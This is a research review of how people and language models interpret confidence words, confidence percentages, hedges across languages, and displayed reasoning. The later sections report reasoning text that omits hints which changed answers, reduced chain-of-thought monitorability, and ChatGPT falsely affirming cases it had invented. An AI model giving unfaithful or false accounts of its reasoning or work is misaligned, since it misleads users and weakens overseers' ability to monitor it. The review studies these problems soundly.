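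So a company can predict fairly well what a million users will take "probable" to mean on average, but not what any one user will. Suppose an assistant attaches the word to answers that are right 75 percent of the time, and users' readings are as spread out as the Dutch ones. A user who takes it to mean 45 percent may ignore answers that are mostly right. Another who takes it to mean 95 percent will act on them and be surprised by how often they are wrong. The stable order of the phrases is not much help to someone with a single answer, who has no second phrase to compare. It could help a user who sees many answers, if the assistant's own use of the phrases follows the same order.

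The probabilities readers assign to confidence words also vary by language. Willems and colleagues review comparisons of English phrases with their French, German and Chinese translations. The average probabilities differed, and the answers in French and Chinese were also more spread out. Rakotondravony and colleagues found that several translated phrases fell well above or below the range of the English originals. An assistant that translates its hedges word for word may therefore convey different probabilities to French and English speakers, even if it is equally accurate in both languages.

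### Context, base rates and severity

People can interpret the same word differently depending on the subject. Willems and colleagues borrow an example from Wallsten and his co-workers, who in 1986 compared forecasts that rain is likely next June in Manchester and in Barcelona. Most people would give Manchester the higher number because they already expect more rain there. The 1986 experiments showed that people's beliefs about an event's base rate, or usual frequency, influence how they interpret the word. Weber and Hilton confirmed this in 1990 and found that the event's severity and emotional charge also matter.

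Whether the base-rate effect is a mistake depends on what the reader is trying to work out. Someone deciding whether to pack an umbrella should use everything they know about Manchester. But if the forecaster already allowed for the local weather when choosing "likely", a reader who adjusts the number again counts the same information twice. A user can't easily tell whether an assistant has already made this adjustment. If it replies that a headache is "possibly" a sign of a tumour, it may have allowed for how rare tumours are, or it may only be listing conditions that cause headaches.

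People seem able to set their own knowledge aside when a researcher asks a clear question. Belem and colleagues repeated their task with general-knowledge statements that were plainly true or false, and again asked what the speaker believed. People's answers matched the reference group's 16.7 percent of the time, down slightly from 17.6 percent in the original task. Users reading an assistant's reply seldom have such a clear question in mind, so their own knowledge could have a larger effect in ordinary use.

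Belem and colleagues cite work by Bonnefon and Villejoubert that explains the effect of severity by expectations of politeness. A patient may suspect that a doctor who says "possibly" is softening bad news, and so take the chance to be higher than the word would normally suggest. People may not expect the same tact from software. If they don't, they could take the chance of a bad outcome to be lower when an assistant calls it possible than when a doctor does, but we can't tell from these studies.

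People who see a phrase without context may imagine one, and each person may imagine something different, so Willems and colleagues wrote twelve deliberately bland sentences about things like an unnamed plan, hotel or team. The average probability people gave a single phrase still differed by as much as 25 points between sentences, mostly for phrases in the middle of the scale. About 73 people saw each combination of phrase and sentence, so chance probably explains some of that gap but not all of it. No sentence consistently produced higher or lower estimates than the rest, which makes the effect hard to correct for. The survey averages are therefore at best a rough guide to how readers will interpret "likely" in an answer about a drug interaction, for example.

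### How language models interpret the words

A language model can interpret confidence words, by giving a number when someone asks what "likely" means or how sure a speaker is, and it can use them in its own answers. A model that interprets these words well may not use them well, and researchers test the two abilities separately.

Belem and colleagues gave their task about Sonia and other speakers to ten models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3. All but two small models, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B, gave numbers in a broadly human pattern. Seven models did better than people on the matching test. Gemini's answers matched those of a randomly chosen participant 25.4 percent of the time and GPT-4's 24.4 percent, against 17.6 percent for the participants themselves. The models scored well because their answers varied less than people's and stayed near the group's most common answer. Their higher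 scores therefore don't show that they understood people better than people do.

The models did worse when the truth of the statement was common knowledge. They were supposed to report how sure the speaker was, but their answers also reflected whether the speaker was right. Across the six models that had matched people best, the average number for the same set of phrases was 7.0 points lower when the statement was false than when it was true. For "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. On a further 400 statements, nine of the ten models showed a gap, ranging from about 6 to 17 points. People showed a much smaller difference. This could affect users who ask an assistant to summarise someone else's cautious report. In an example from June 2024, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages that both called their conclusion "probable". Its headline was confident for the passage about climate change and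 weaker for the passage linking vaccines to autism.

These models are now old, but a comparison from August 2026 found similar results on the basic task. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, from the small Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a number from 0 to 100 on 11 expressions, ten times each and without a surrounding sentence. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do in Mosteller and Youtz's benchmark, and their numbers were very close to the human figures for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". But they averaged about 51 for "possible", compared with 37 for people.

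The models also rated the other words as more probable than people do. The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 in the human benchmark and almost 96 for the models, so the models rated the two words an average of about five points higher. The excess was slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but Petridis and colleagues treat that difference as only suggestive. They also acknowledge that they tried only one wording of each prompt and that the benchmark is decades old, so part of the gap could reflect a change in how people understand the words.

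Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a word to describe it, and later asked what number that word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number, and Claude Opus 4.5's were within 6.6. Answering 50 every time would give an average error of 25, and four of the smaller models did worse than that. Mistral-7B was off by 27 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from chance. Asking models to explain their numbers generally made each one more consistent with itself but increased the differences between models. When asked to explain, GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, assigned a 90 percent chance to "impossible".

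Petridis and colleagues argue from the higher ratings that if a medical assistant describes side effects as "unlikely", the patient will assume a smaller chance than the model's own estimate. That follows only if the model chooses "unlikely" when its estimate equals the number it would give for the word, and their experiments don't test this. In the consistency check, the researchers supplied the numbers rather than using the model's confidence in an answer it had just given.

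### How language models use the words

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, from May 2026, directly tests how models use hedges. The researchers gave 13 models 11 sets of questions and told them to answer briefly and, when unsure, to use at most one hedge per sentence. They estimated a model's internal confidence in each sentence by asking it the question repeatedly and measuring the share of new answers that did not contradict the sentence. For each hedge, they then averaged these shares over all the sentences in which the model had used it.

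This is a more lenient test than asking whether models hedge as people do. If a model always used "perhaps" when it was nearly certain, the hedge would still be informative, because users could in principle learn the habit. Within one set of questions the models did fairly well. The average for a hedge predicted the internal confidence of new sentences containing it with an error of 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different set of questions the error was 0.12 to 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A user who had learned how much confidence GPT-5's "I think" reflected on one kind of question could easily be misled on another. Difficulty explains part of this, because for several models a given hedge tended to reflect higher internal confidence on easier question sets, where the model was more accurate.

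The hedges also differed little from one another. The researchers divided the standard deviation of each model's hedge averages by their mean and got values from 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B. If the mean is 0.80, a value of 0.08 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 points, whereas people place "possible" and "almost certain" tens of points apart. The models' internal confidence generally covered the whole range from 0 to 1, but their choice of hedge reflected little of that variation.

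For most of the models, whether a sentence contained a hedge was a more dependable signal than which hedge it contained. Most models kept their hedges in a fairly consistent order from one set of questions to another, with an average rank correlation of 0.68 or more, but this ranking included sentences with no hedge. When the researchers left those sentences out, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Human readers rank the phrases consistently, so they are likely to see distinctions in an assistant's wording that mean little.

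A model's internal confidence can differ from its accuracy. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared models' confidence phrases with the accuracy of their answers. They first used earlier studies to compile a table of how people interpret 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. Then they prompted GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to express its uncertainty in such phrases while answering SciQ, a set of science questions. An algorithm gave each phrase the value that best helped predict which answers were correct.

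| Phrase | People's average reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| "absolutely certain" | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| "confident" | 0.900 | 0.839 |
| "almost certain" | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| "I think" | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| "very likely" | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| "likely" | 0.655 | 0.000 |

The right-hand column describes how GPT-4o used the phrases, not the numbers it would give if asked what they mean. All the published values for GPT-4o are multiples of 1/31 and run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests that they were rescaled to put the lowest phrase at 0 whatever its real success rate. The zero for "likely" therefore does not show that every answer with that word was wrong. The fitting used only 300 questions from each set, so rarer phrases probably rest on few examples. The order of the phrases is better evidence than the values, but it is odd, because "I think" was a better sign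 of a correct answer than "very likely", which people read as much stronger.

Duan and colleagues also tested how well the human readings separate correct answers from incorrect ones. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The human readings did better than guessing in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. For GPT-4o on SciQ, they also did better than two standard measures of a model's uncertainty. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 0.41, so a reader who took its phrases in the ordinary sense would have trusted its wrong answers slightly more than its right ones. Fitted values raised this score to about 0.6. The prompts included a list of phrases and worked examples, which most users don't supply, so an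 assistant's everyday hedges could be better or worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Belem and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, and its average numbers for the 14 phrases were within about 6 points of the human averages, closer than a typical participant's. GPT-4o thus interpreted confidence words much as people do, but in Duan and colleagues' experiment it used some of them in a different order. Asking an assistant what it means by "very likely" is therefore a poor check on its answers. A reply of "about 85 percent" would fairly describe how people use the phrase, but would not tell the user how often the assistant is right when it uses it.

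## What people think an assistant's confidence refers to, and how they act on it

An interface that prints "85% confident" is less vague than one that prints "likely", because every user sees the same number. But the label doesn't specify what the number is a percentage of. One user may think it means that the answer is probably right, and another that most of the answer is right. If a researcher asked both for a number, both would say 85, so a survey like those in the last section would record them as agreeing even though they interpreted the label differently.

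### What the percentage is a percentage of

Warren and colleagues found several such differences among ordinary users. Their paper dates from October 2026, but they collected the data between March and June 2025, so the participants were used to older assistants. Four of the six authors list an affiliation with Meta, which has its own chatbot.

Warren and colleagues began by interviewing eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI tools at least weekly. Each hour-long interview included the researchers' mock-ups of the medicine chatbot, some with "85%" under one reply and "30%" under the next. Some participants took the percentage to be the probability that the reply was right. Others took it to be the share of the reply that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One said it suggested that the reply was "100% accurate to what the source said". Another thought that high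 confidence meant the assistant had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. In their discussion, the researchers add that the percentage could also be read as the level of agreement among sources.

Several participants switched between interpretations during the interview. They may not have settled on one before the interview. The materials could also have influenced them, since one mock-up said the confidence rating depended on source quality. If people switch this easily, a survey that asks each person once will make their views look firmer than they are.

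Eight interviews can show that different readings exist but not how common each one is. If one user in ten held a particular reading, a random group of eight would still have a 43 percent chance of including nobody who held it. This group was also not a random sample of users, since all eight were under 30 and three were under 18.

### What each reading tells a user to check

Suppose a reply about a medicine makes 20 claims, cites several web pages, and has "85% confident" written under it. What the user needs to do next depends on what they think the 85% refers to.

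| Reading of "85%" | What it implies about the reply | What the user still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | About 15 in 100 replies like this one are wrong | The whole reply, if a mistake would be costly |
| Share that is right | About 17 of the claims are right and 3 are wrong | Every claim, to find the wrong ones |
| Fidelity to the source | About 17 of the claims match the cited pages | Whether the pages are reliable, and where the other claims came from |
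| Agreement among sources | About 85 percent of the sources support the reply | Whether the sources are independent, and why the others differ |
| Proof of checking | The assistant has already verified the reply | Nothing |

The first two readings sound alike but imply very different error rates. If mistakes in different claims are independent and equally likely, an 85 percent chance that all 20 claims are right means each claim has about a 99 percent chance of being right. If each claim has only an 85 percent chance, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.85 to the 20th power, or about 4 percent. A patient who needs every dose instruction to be correct faces a 15 percent risk of at least one mistake under the first reading, but should expect mistakes under the second.

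The readings also lead people to react differently when they find a mistake. Someone who expects three wrong claims has found one of them and may still trust most of the rest. If they took 85 percent as the chance that the whole reply was correct, they learn from the mistake that it isn't.

A user who thinks the label describes how faithfully the answer reflects a source could check only that the quotations match, even if the page is ten years out of date. Agreement among sources is reassuring only if they reached their conclusions separately, and health websites often copy from one another. Warren and colleagues worry most about the last row of the table, because a user who thinks the assistant has already verified its answer will probably check less than one who sees a 15 percent chance of error.

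The correct reading depends on how the software calculates the number. If the software uses the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, none of the five readings describes the number exactly. Interview participants often asked how the assistant had arrived at its score. Most preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because percentages seemed more exact, but some objected that a percentage is vague if nobody explains what it measures.

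### Checking habits and first impressions

In May 2025 Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month, with quotas to make the sample resemble the US adult population. They asked how people check answers, but not what they think confidence means, so the results don't show how common each interpretation is. The share who said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident ranged from 79 percent for health advice to 59 percent for everyday questions such as recipes. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer. People more often looked the matter up online or reviewed the sources the chatbot gave. Only 14 of the 1,000 said they always checked, and 39 said they never did.

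These are people's own accounts of their habits. The third study, in June 2025, was an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a pushed block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The researchers randomly varied whether the answer was right and what appeared with it. Some people saw no indicator, while others saw a small high or low confidence label, the same information in a more prominent bubble, a confidence percentage (85% or 30%), icons for the sources, or the icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree". Participants had to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds before rating the answer and the chatbot.

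People who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy 3.77 on average, and those who saw a low-confidence one rated it 3.62, on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). This difference is small, since the standard deviation within each group was about 0.9. A randomly chosen person from the high-confidence group would give a higher rating than one from the low-confidence group only about 55 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Whether the answer was right made nearly the same difference, with right answers averaging 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. Participants were therefore poor at spotting wrong answers, even though one of these was advice to water a snake plant every day.

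If people had read the numbers as chances of being right and simply adopted them, the gap would probably have been much larger than 0.15. Spreading 0 to 100 percent evenly over the five-point scale, for example, would put 85 percent at 4.4 and 30 percent at 2.2, a difference of 2.2 points. The reported averages combine percentages with the other indicators, but the effect of high versus low confidence did not differ significantly between the designs. Participants had nothing to lose by being wrong, and they may also have overlooked the indicator, judged the answer by its content, or taken the number to mean something other than accuracy.

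Most interviewees preferred percentages, but in the experiment, participants who saw percentages reported the lowest trust before learning whether the answer was right. Their trust was significantly lower than that of participants who saw the small labels or the source icons, though by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. People may like seeing a precise number without trusting the chatbot more because of it. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators had less effect on medical questions, but they found no significant interaction between confidence and topic in their analysis of perceived accuracy.

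Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust. Trust now differed by almost two standard deviations between people who had seen a right answer and those who had seen a wrong one. This is unsurprising, since people who know whether an answer is right don't need an indicator to judge it. Outside experiments, users often don't find out, so the trust ratings given before the reveal probably reflect everyday use better.

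Trust also fell further on average among people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41 points). Warren and colleagues think people judge a confident mistake especially harshly, which fits what the interviewees said they would do. One of them said he would be "very mad" and would probably stop using AI. But people who saw high confidence also started with more favourable opinions and so had further to fall, which could explain part of the difference.

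### Doubt about the assistant and doubt about the subject

A hedge can also leave it unclear who is uncertain. "I'm not sure" refers to the assistant, while "it's not clear" could mean that doctors themselves don't know. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of wording in an experiment where 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Three groups saw answers, with links to sources, from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the questions. One of these groups saw answers without hedges. For another, half the answers had a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for the third, half had an impersonal one such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". A fourth group worked without the search engine.

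Participants who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the system's answers, agreed with them less often and got more questions right than those who saw no hedges. An exploratory analysis suggested that they did better because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but these were weaker and not statistically significant. This is not firm evidence that the two wordings work differently, because a weak effect can miss significance by chance.

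Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. Participants could still benefit from the hedges, because any reason to look elsewhere helps when the system is right only half the time. Suppose one person accepts all eight answers and gets four right. Another accepts the four unhedged answers, two of which are right, then researches the other four questions and gets three right, for a total of five. Had all eight answers been right, the second person would have scored seven and the first eight. The experiment therefore shows that hedges can make people more careful, but whether this improves their answers depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how good their own research is.

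Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with the system is also an imperfect measure of reliance, because a participant may reach the same answer independently. Comparing randomly assigned groups deals with much of this problem.

People may respond less to impersonal hedges because they take them to describe the state of medical knowledge. A user who thinks the experts disagree has less reason to expect a better answer elsewhere. The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation, but *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for the underlying distinction. In early trials, the researchers found that "I'm certain it's" and "It's certain it's" differed so much in meaning that they could not use the pair to isolate the effect of a personal pronoun.

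### Warmth and subject matter

The main experiments by Zhou and colleagues used a trivia game, each with 50 new American participants. A player saw a question and the start of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not the answer. The player then chose to rely on the agent or to look the answer up later. Relying on a right answer won points, relying on a wrong one lost them, and looking it up scored zero. Because the answer was hidden, players had to go by the wording. This makes the effect of the wording easier to measure, but in ordinary use people can judge the answer too.

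How often people rely on a phrase is not the same as the probability they attach to it. Suppose a player thinks the answer has a chance *p* of being right, gains *g* points if it is and loses *l* if it isn't. Relying is worthwhile on average when

p > l / (g + l).

If the gain and the loss are equal, the cut-off is 50 percent, and a player who takes "I think" to mean 60 percent should rely on it every time. If a mistake costs four times as much as a right answer gains, the cut-off is 80 percent and the same player should never rely on it. So when *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on "I'm fairly sure it's" 68 percent of the time and "I'm pretty sure it's" 52 percent, these are not the chances people thought the phrases conveyed. (All its published rates are multiples of 4 percent, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, too few to make much of a 16-point gap.)

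In the first experiment by Zhou and colleagues, two agents used the same confidence phrases, but one began half its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" The greetings raised ratings of the agent's warmth by 33 percent and of its competence by 8 percent, but they raised reliance by only 1.7 percent on average, and by 2.9 percent for the most effective greeting.

The same experiment found a larger difference in reliance, 30 percent, between people who formed different opinions of the agent's competence, but this is not the effect of adding a greeting. Zhou and colleagues grouped participants by how much their opinion of the agent had changed, and across these groups the correlation between perceived competence and reliance was 0.96. Averaging within groups removes much of the individual variation, which tends to raise correlations. In a separate regression, perceived competence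 explained 33 percent of the variation in reliance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.57, while warmth explained 7 percent. Participants rated the agents after playing, so some may have called an agent competent because they had relied on it.

The subject of the question affected players' reliance more than a greeting did. In another experiment, players saw the same range of phrases in questions about mathematics, abstract algebra, philosophy, world religion and law. They relied on phrases of moderate confidence, such as "I believe it's", 58.5 percent of the time in mathematics and 49.6 percent in law. They relied on hedges 14.6 percent of the time in mathematics and 7.3 percent in law. The pattern was less clear for strong phrases, which they relied on 90.1 percent of the time in mathematics, 89.1 percent in philosophy and 83.3 percent in law.

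Zhou and colleagues suggest that people think computers are good at calculation. If so, players who saw "I believe it's" on a mathematics question may have judged the answer more likely to be right. But people may also rely more on algebra answers because algebra problems are hard to look up. In that case, players could have given the phrase the same probability in both subjects but accepted a lower probability before relying on an algebra answer. The game recorded only whether players relied on the agent, so its results can't distinguish these explanations. In another of the experiments, reliance on a phrase also depended on which other phrases the agent used, which bears on how people's interpretations of these phrases form over time.

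### Reliance in different languages

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, used a similar trivia task with people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. For each pair of languages, they recruited 45 people who reported advanced proficiency. Each person answered 30 difficult geography questions in each language, deciding each time whether to rely on a reply that began with a phrase expressing weak, moderate or strong confidence, or had no such phrase. The researchers left out Mandarin because the models seldom produced weak phrases in it.

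| Language | Reliance on strong phrases | How the same people responded, compared with English |
|---|---|---|
| French | 54.5% | About the same for phrases of confidence |
| German | 61.9% | Lower for strong phrases, no significant difference for weak or moderate ones |
| Japanese | 78.9% | Higher for weak, moderate and strong phrases |

The English rate for strong phrases, 66.3 percent, is an average over all three groups, so the middle column can mislead. French has the lowest rate, 12 points below the English average, but the French speakers treated phrases in their two languages about the same. They were presumably more cautious than the other groups in English too. If so, much of the French gap comes from who took part and has little to do with how they understand French confidence words.

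The Japanese result is more informative because it compares each person with themselves, which removes stable differences of this kind. The same people relied more on a confidence phrase when it was in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues explain the result for weak phrases by how common hedging is in ordinary Japanese. If speakers use "I think" out of habit or politeness, listeners learn to ignore it. The models also hedged more in Japanese. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to include confidence phrases, 59 percent of those it produced in Japanese were weak, whereas 96 percent of those in English were moderate or strong.

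That explanation is about how people read the words, and it could cover the strong phrases too, because "certainly" may sound more emphatic in a language where speakers usually hedge. But people might equally be more willing to rely on an assistant in Japanese whatever phrase it uses, perhaps because they expect it to do well in that language or find looking things up less convenient. Replies without a confidence phrase offer a partial test, since a general willingness to rely on the assistant should raise reliance on those as well. Rathi and colleagues describe the Japanese increase only for replies with a phrase. If reliance on plain replies really didn't change, the difference more likely comes from how people read the phrases. People relied slightly less on plain replies in French and German than in English, which hints that one person's willingness to rely on an assistant can vary between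 their two languages.

The phrases may not have been equally strong across languages. For each language, three annotators rated GPT-4o's phrases from 1 to 7, and the researchers grouped the ratings into weak, moderate and strong. Agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.45 for English, 0.44 for French, 0.38 for German and 0.37 for Japanese. Rathi and colleagues consider this enough to compare the languages, but the Japanese annotators could agree perfectly on what counts as weak in Japanese and still use a different standard from the English annotators. The researchers also chose annotators partly for how well they matched the researchers' own ratings of 15 examples, so the kappas may overstate agreement among ordinary speakers.

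Rathi and colleagues also estimate the risk of relying on a confident mistake. On a set of exam-style questions, 14.9 percent of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers in Japanese were wrong, compared with 11.3 percent in English. They multiply these error rates by the reliance rates to get 11.7 percent for Japanese and 7.5 percent for English, and conclude that Japanese users face about one and a half times the risk. The calculation covers only strongly worded answers, which made up 42 percent of GPT-4o's English replies. If fewer than about 27 percent of its Japanese replies were strongly worded, Japanese users would rely on confident mistakes less often overall than English users. Mistakes with weak or moderate wording would add to the totals in both languages.

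Researchers could test whether speakers read the words differently or rely on them more readily by asking the same bilingual people what chance of being right each phrase conveys and whether they would act on it. If people gave the Japanese phrases higher percentages than the English ones, they would be reading the words differently. If the percentages matched but reliance still differed, people would be applying different cut-offs for how likely an answer must be to be right before they act on it. Rakotondravony and colleagues' drawing task covers only the first question, and their five languages did not include Japanese.

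## How people read displayed reasoning and explanations

When an assistant says "I'm fairly sure", a user has only its word for how likely the answer is to be right. Displayed reasoning seems to offer more, because the user can follow the steps. People can read those steps as an argument for the answer or as a record of how the software produced it. In the phone-contract example, a user can check the argument with a calculator, but can't tell from reading the steps whether the software produced the answer that way.

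### Reasoning text, summaries and later explanations

An assistant may show users its reasoning text, a summary of that text, or an explanation generated after the answer. The model continues from its reasoning text when it writes the answer, so that text can affect the answer. A summary can mislead by omitting or changing parts of the reasoning text, and even an accurate summary is only as faithful as the text it condenses. A user who asks, "Why did you pick that contract?" gets an explanation generated after the answer. This explanation can't have helped produce the answer, so it is faithful only if the reasons it gives influenced the model when it produced the answer.

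Users of commercial assistants seldom see the full reasoning text. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, point out that the display may be just a status label such as "planning" or "analysing". Outside researchers can't compare a summary with text they can't see, so many of the experiments below use models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, whose reasoning text is public.

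### What reasoning text leaves out

The best-known test of faithfulness comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, presumably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning text mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 percent. Both models are now old, so these rates are little guide to current assistants. The experiment showed that reasoning text can omit something that changed the answer, but not that the written steps had no effect on the answer, since a model could use both the hint and the steps.

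AI companies also care about monitorability, which is how well someone reading a model's reasoning text can detect what the model is doing. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Trained staff or software usually do the monitoring and look for particular kinds of misconduct, so monitorability does not measure how well ordinary users understand the text. But users are unlikely to notice what a dedicated monitor misses.

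### Explanations given afterwards

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that an assistant's explanation of an earlier answer is only another output. The model generates it just as it generated the answer, without looking up which parameters or activations were involved the first time. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to describe. His example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and that legal databases contained them. (The next section takes up false accounts from two other assistants, Replit's and Grok.)

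Sarkar's conclusion depends on the model having no access to its earlier processing. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this at Anthropic by changing a model's activations and asking it about the change. To create an "all capitals" signal, for example, he recorded the activations for a text in capitals and subtracted those for a comparison text. He then added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it detected an injected thought. In a successful trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported something to do with loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the signal.

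In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When they asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when they also added a "bread" signal to the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account of the reply therefore depended partly on those earlier activations, which counts against the strongest form of Sarkar's claim.

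However, Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, detected and named the injected concept only about 20 percent of the time, even with the most favourable settings. Lindsey also warns that the model may invent the other details in a successful reply, such as a remark that the thought stood out unnaturally. A reply can therefore mix statements based on the model's internal state with invented ones, and users cannot tell which are which.

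Critics have asked how much introspection such tests require. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed a model nine numbered sentences, altered its activations at one of them and asked which one. OLMo 3 32B, an open model, was right 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent by chance, but a simple classifier trained on the activations scored 99.1 percent. The classifier had already reached 98.3 percent early in the model's training, when the model's own answers were still at chance, and it scored 37.2 percent on an untrained network with random weights. The alteration evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model can report it without any general ability to inspect its own processing. Rubin and colleagues say that this does not rule out introspection. Their task also required the model only to locate a change, whereas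 Lindsey's model had to name a concept.

Other experiments avoid artificial signals. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) trained a model to choose products for 100 invented characters. Each character had hidden preferences, such as how much price and noise mattered in a washing machine. The training showed the model which product to choose but never described the preferences. The researchers then asked the model to state the preferences and compared its answers with those implied by its choices. Early in training, the preferences implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden ones, but its stated preferences had a correlation of only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. Later in training, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83. A model can therefore become good at a task before it can accurately describe what it does, and someone who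 read only the descriptions would not know which stage they came from.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that models generally predict their own behaviour better than other models can predict it, such as which side of an ethical dilemma they would choose after longer reasoning. But a model that can predict its behaviour may not be able to explain it, just as a person may know that they will order coffee without knowing why they prefer it to tea.

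None of these experiments tests the ordinary case, in which a user asks why the assistant recommended one contract over another. They suggest that a later explanation can sometimes draw on the model's earlier processing. But a user who treats a particular explanation as a record of that processing is relying on an ability that works intermittently in the laboratory, and nobody can tell from the wording whether it worked.

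### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

Even when reasoning text affects what comes next, readers may misjudge which parts have an effect. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with 15 school-level arithmetic problems that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 both solved correctly. They split each model's reasoning text into sentences and chose one as the target, then deleted only one earlier sentence and had the model write the target again. A second language model rated how similar the new sentence was to the original. They counted the deleted sentence as a cause of the target if the meaning had clearly changed and as having no influence if it had stayed much the same, leaving out the cases in between.

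They turned the results into 50 questions for 80 people, all native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. Each question showed the problem, the reasoning up to the target, and four marked sentences. Participants had to identify the only one whose deletion changed the target. As a hint, they also saw the beginning of the sentence the model wrote after the deletion.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer among the four options is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that remark the model began to discuss what it should find first. Another option, which is wrong, says how many sprints he runs and how long they are.

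Participants were right 29 percent of the time on average, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and nobody scored above 48 percent. Those who had studied science or engineering did no better than the others, nor did those who already knew about reasoning text. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds on a question, and those who took longer over a question were no more likely to get it right.

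The participants often agreed with one another, however. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of them chose the same answer. If all 80 had guessed, the most popular option would have attracted only about 31 percent of them on average. Yet the popular answer was right on just 40 percent of these questions. (The abstract gives 42 percent, which is impossible with 25 questions, since 10 right answers make 40 percent and 11 make 44.) Levy and colleagues describe this consensus as "a shared illusion".

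### What the 40 percent does and doesn't show

The readers' shared choices were clearly unreliable, but "illusion" may be too strong. If popularity had nothing to do with being right, the most popular answer would still be right a quarter of the time. Ten or more out of 25 would then occur by luck about 7 percent of the time, so this result doesn't clearly beat chance. But 25 questions are too few to settle the matter, because a true success rate anywhere from about 21 to 61 percent would be compatible with 10 right answers. The larger set is a little more encouraging. Levy and colleagues also report 40 percent for the most popular answers when they require only 30 percent agreement. If that covers all 50 questions, it means 20 right answers, which luck would produce only about 1.4 percent of the time. The most popular answer was thus a weak guide to the right one, and stronger agreement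 did not make it a better guide. (A later section discusses when agreement is evidence of truth.)

Scores also depended on which model had written the text. Participants were right 37.8 percent of the time on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9 percent on Qwen-3's. The second figure is below chance, so whatever people looked for in Qwen-3's text tended to lead them away from the right sentence. Levy and colleagues found that the difference between the models was highly significant, but their test accounted for differences between participants and not between questions. Each model supplied only about 25 questions, so one question that everybody got right instead of wrong would raise a model's average by four points. The result would probably hold for another 80 people answering the same questions, but it might not hold for new questions.

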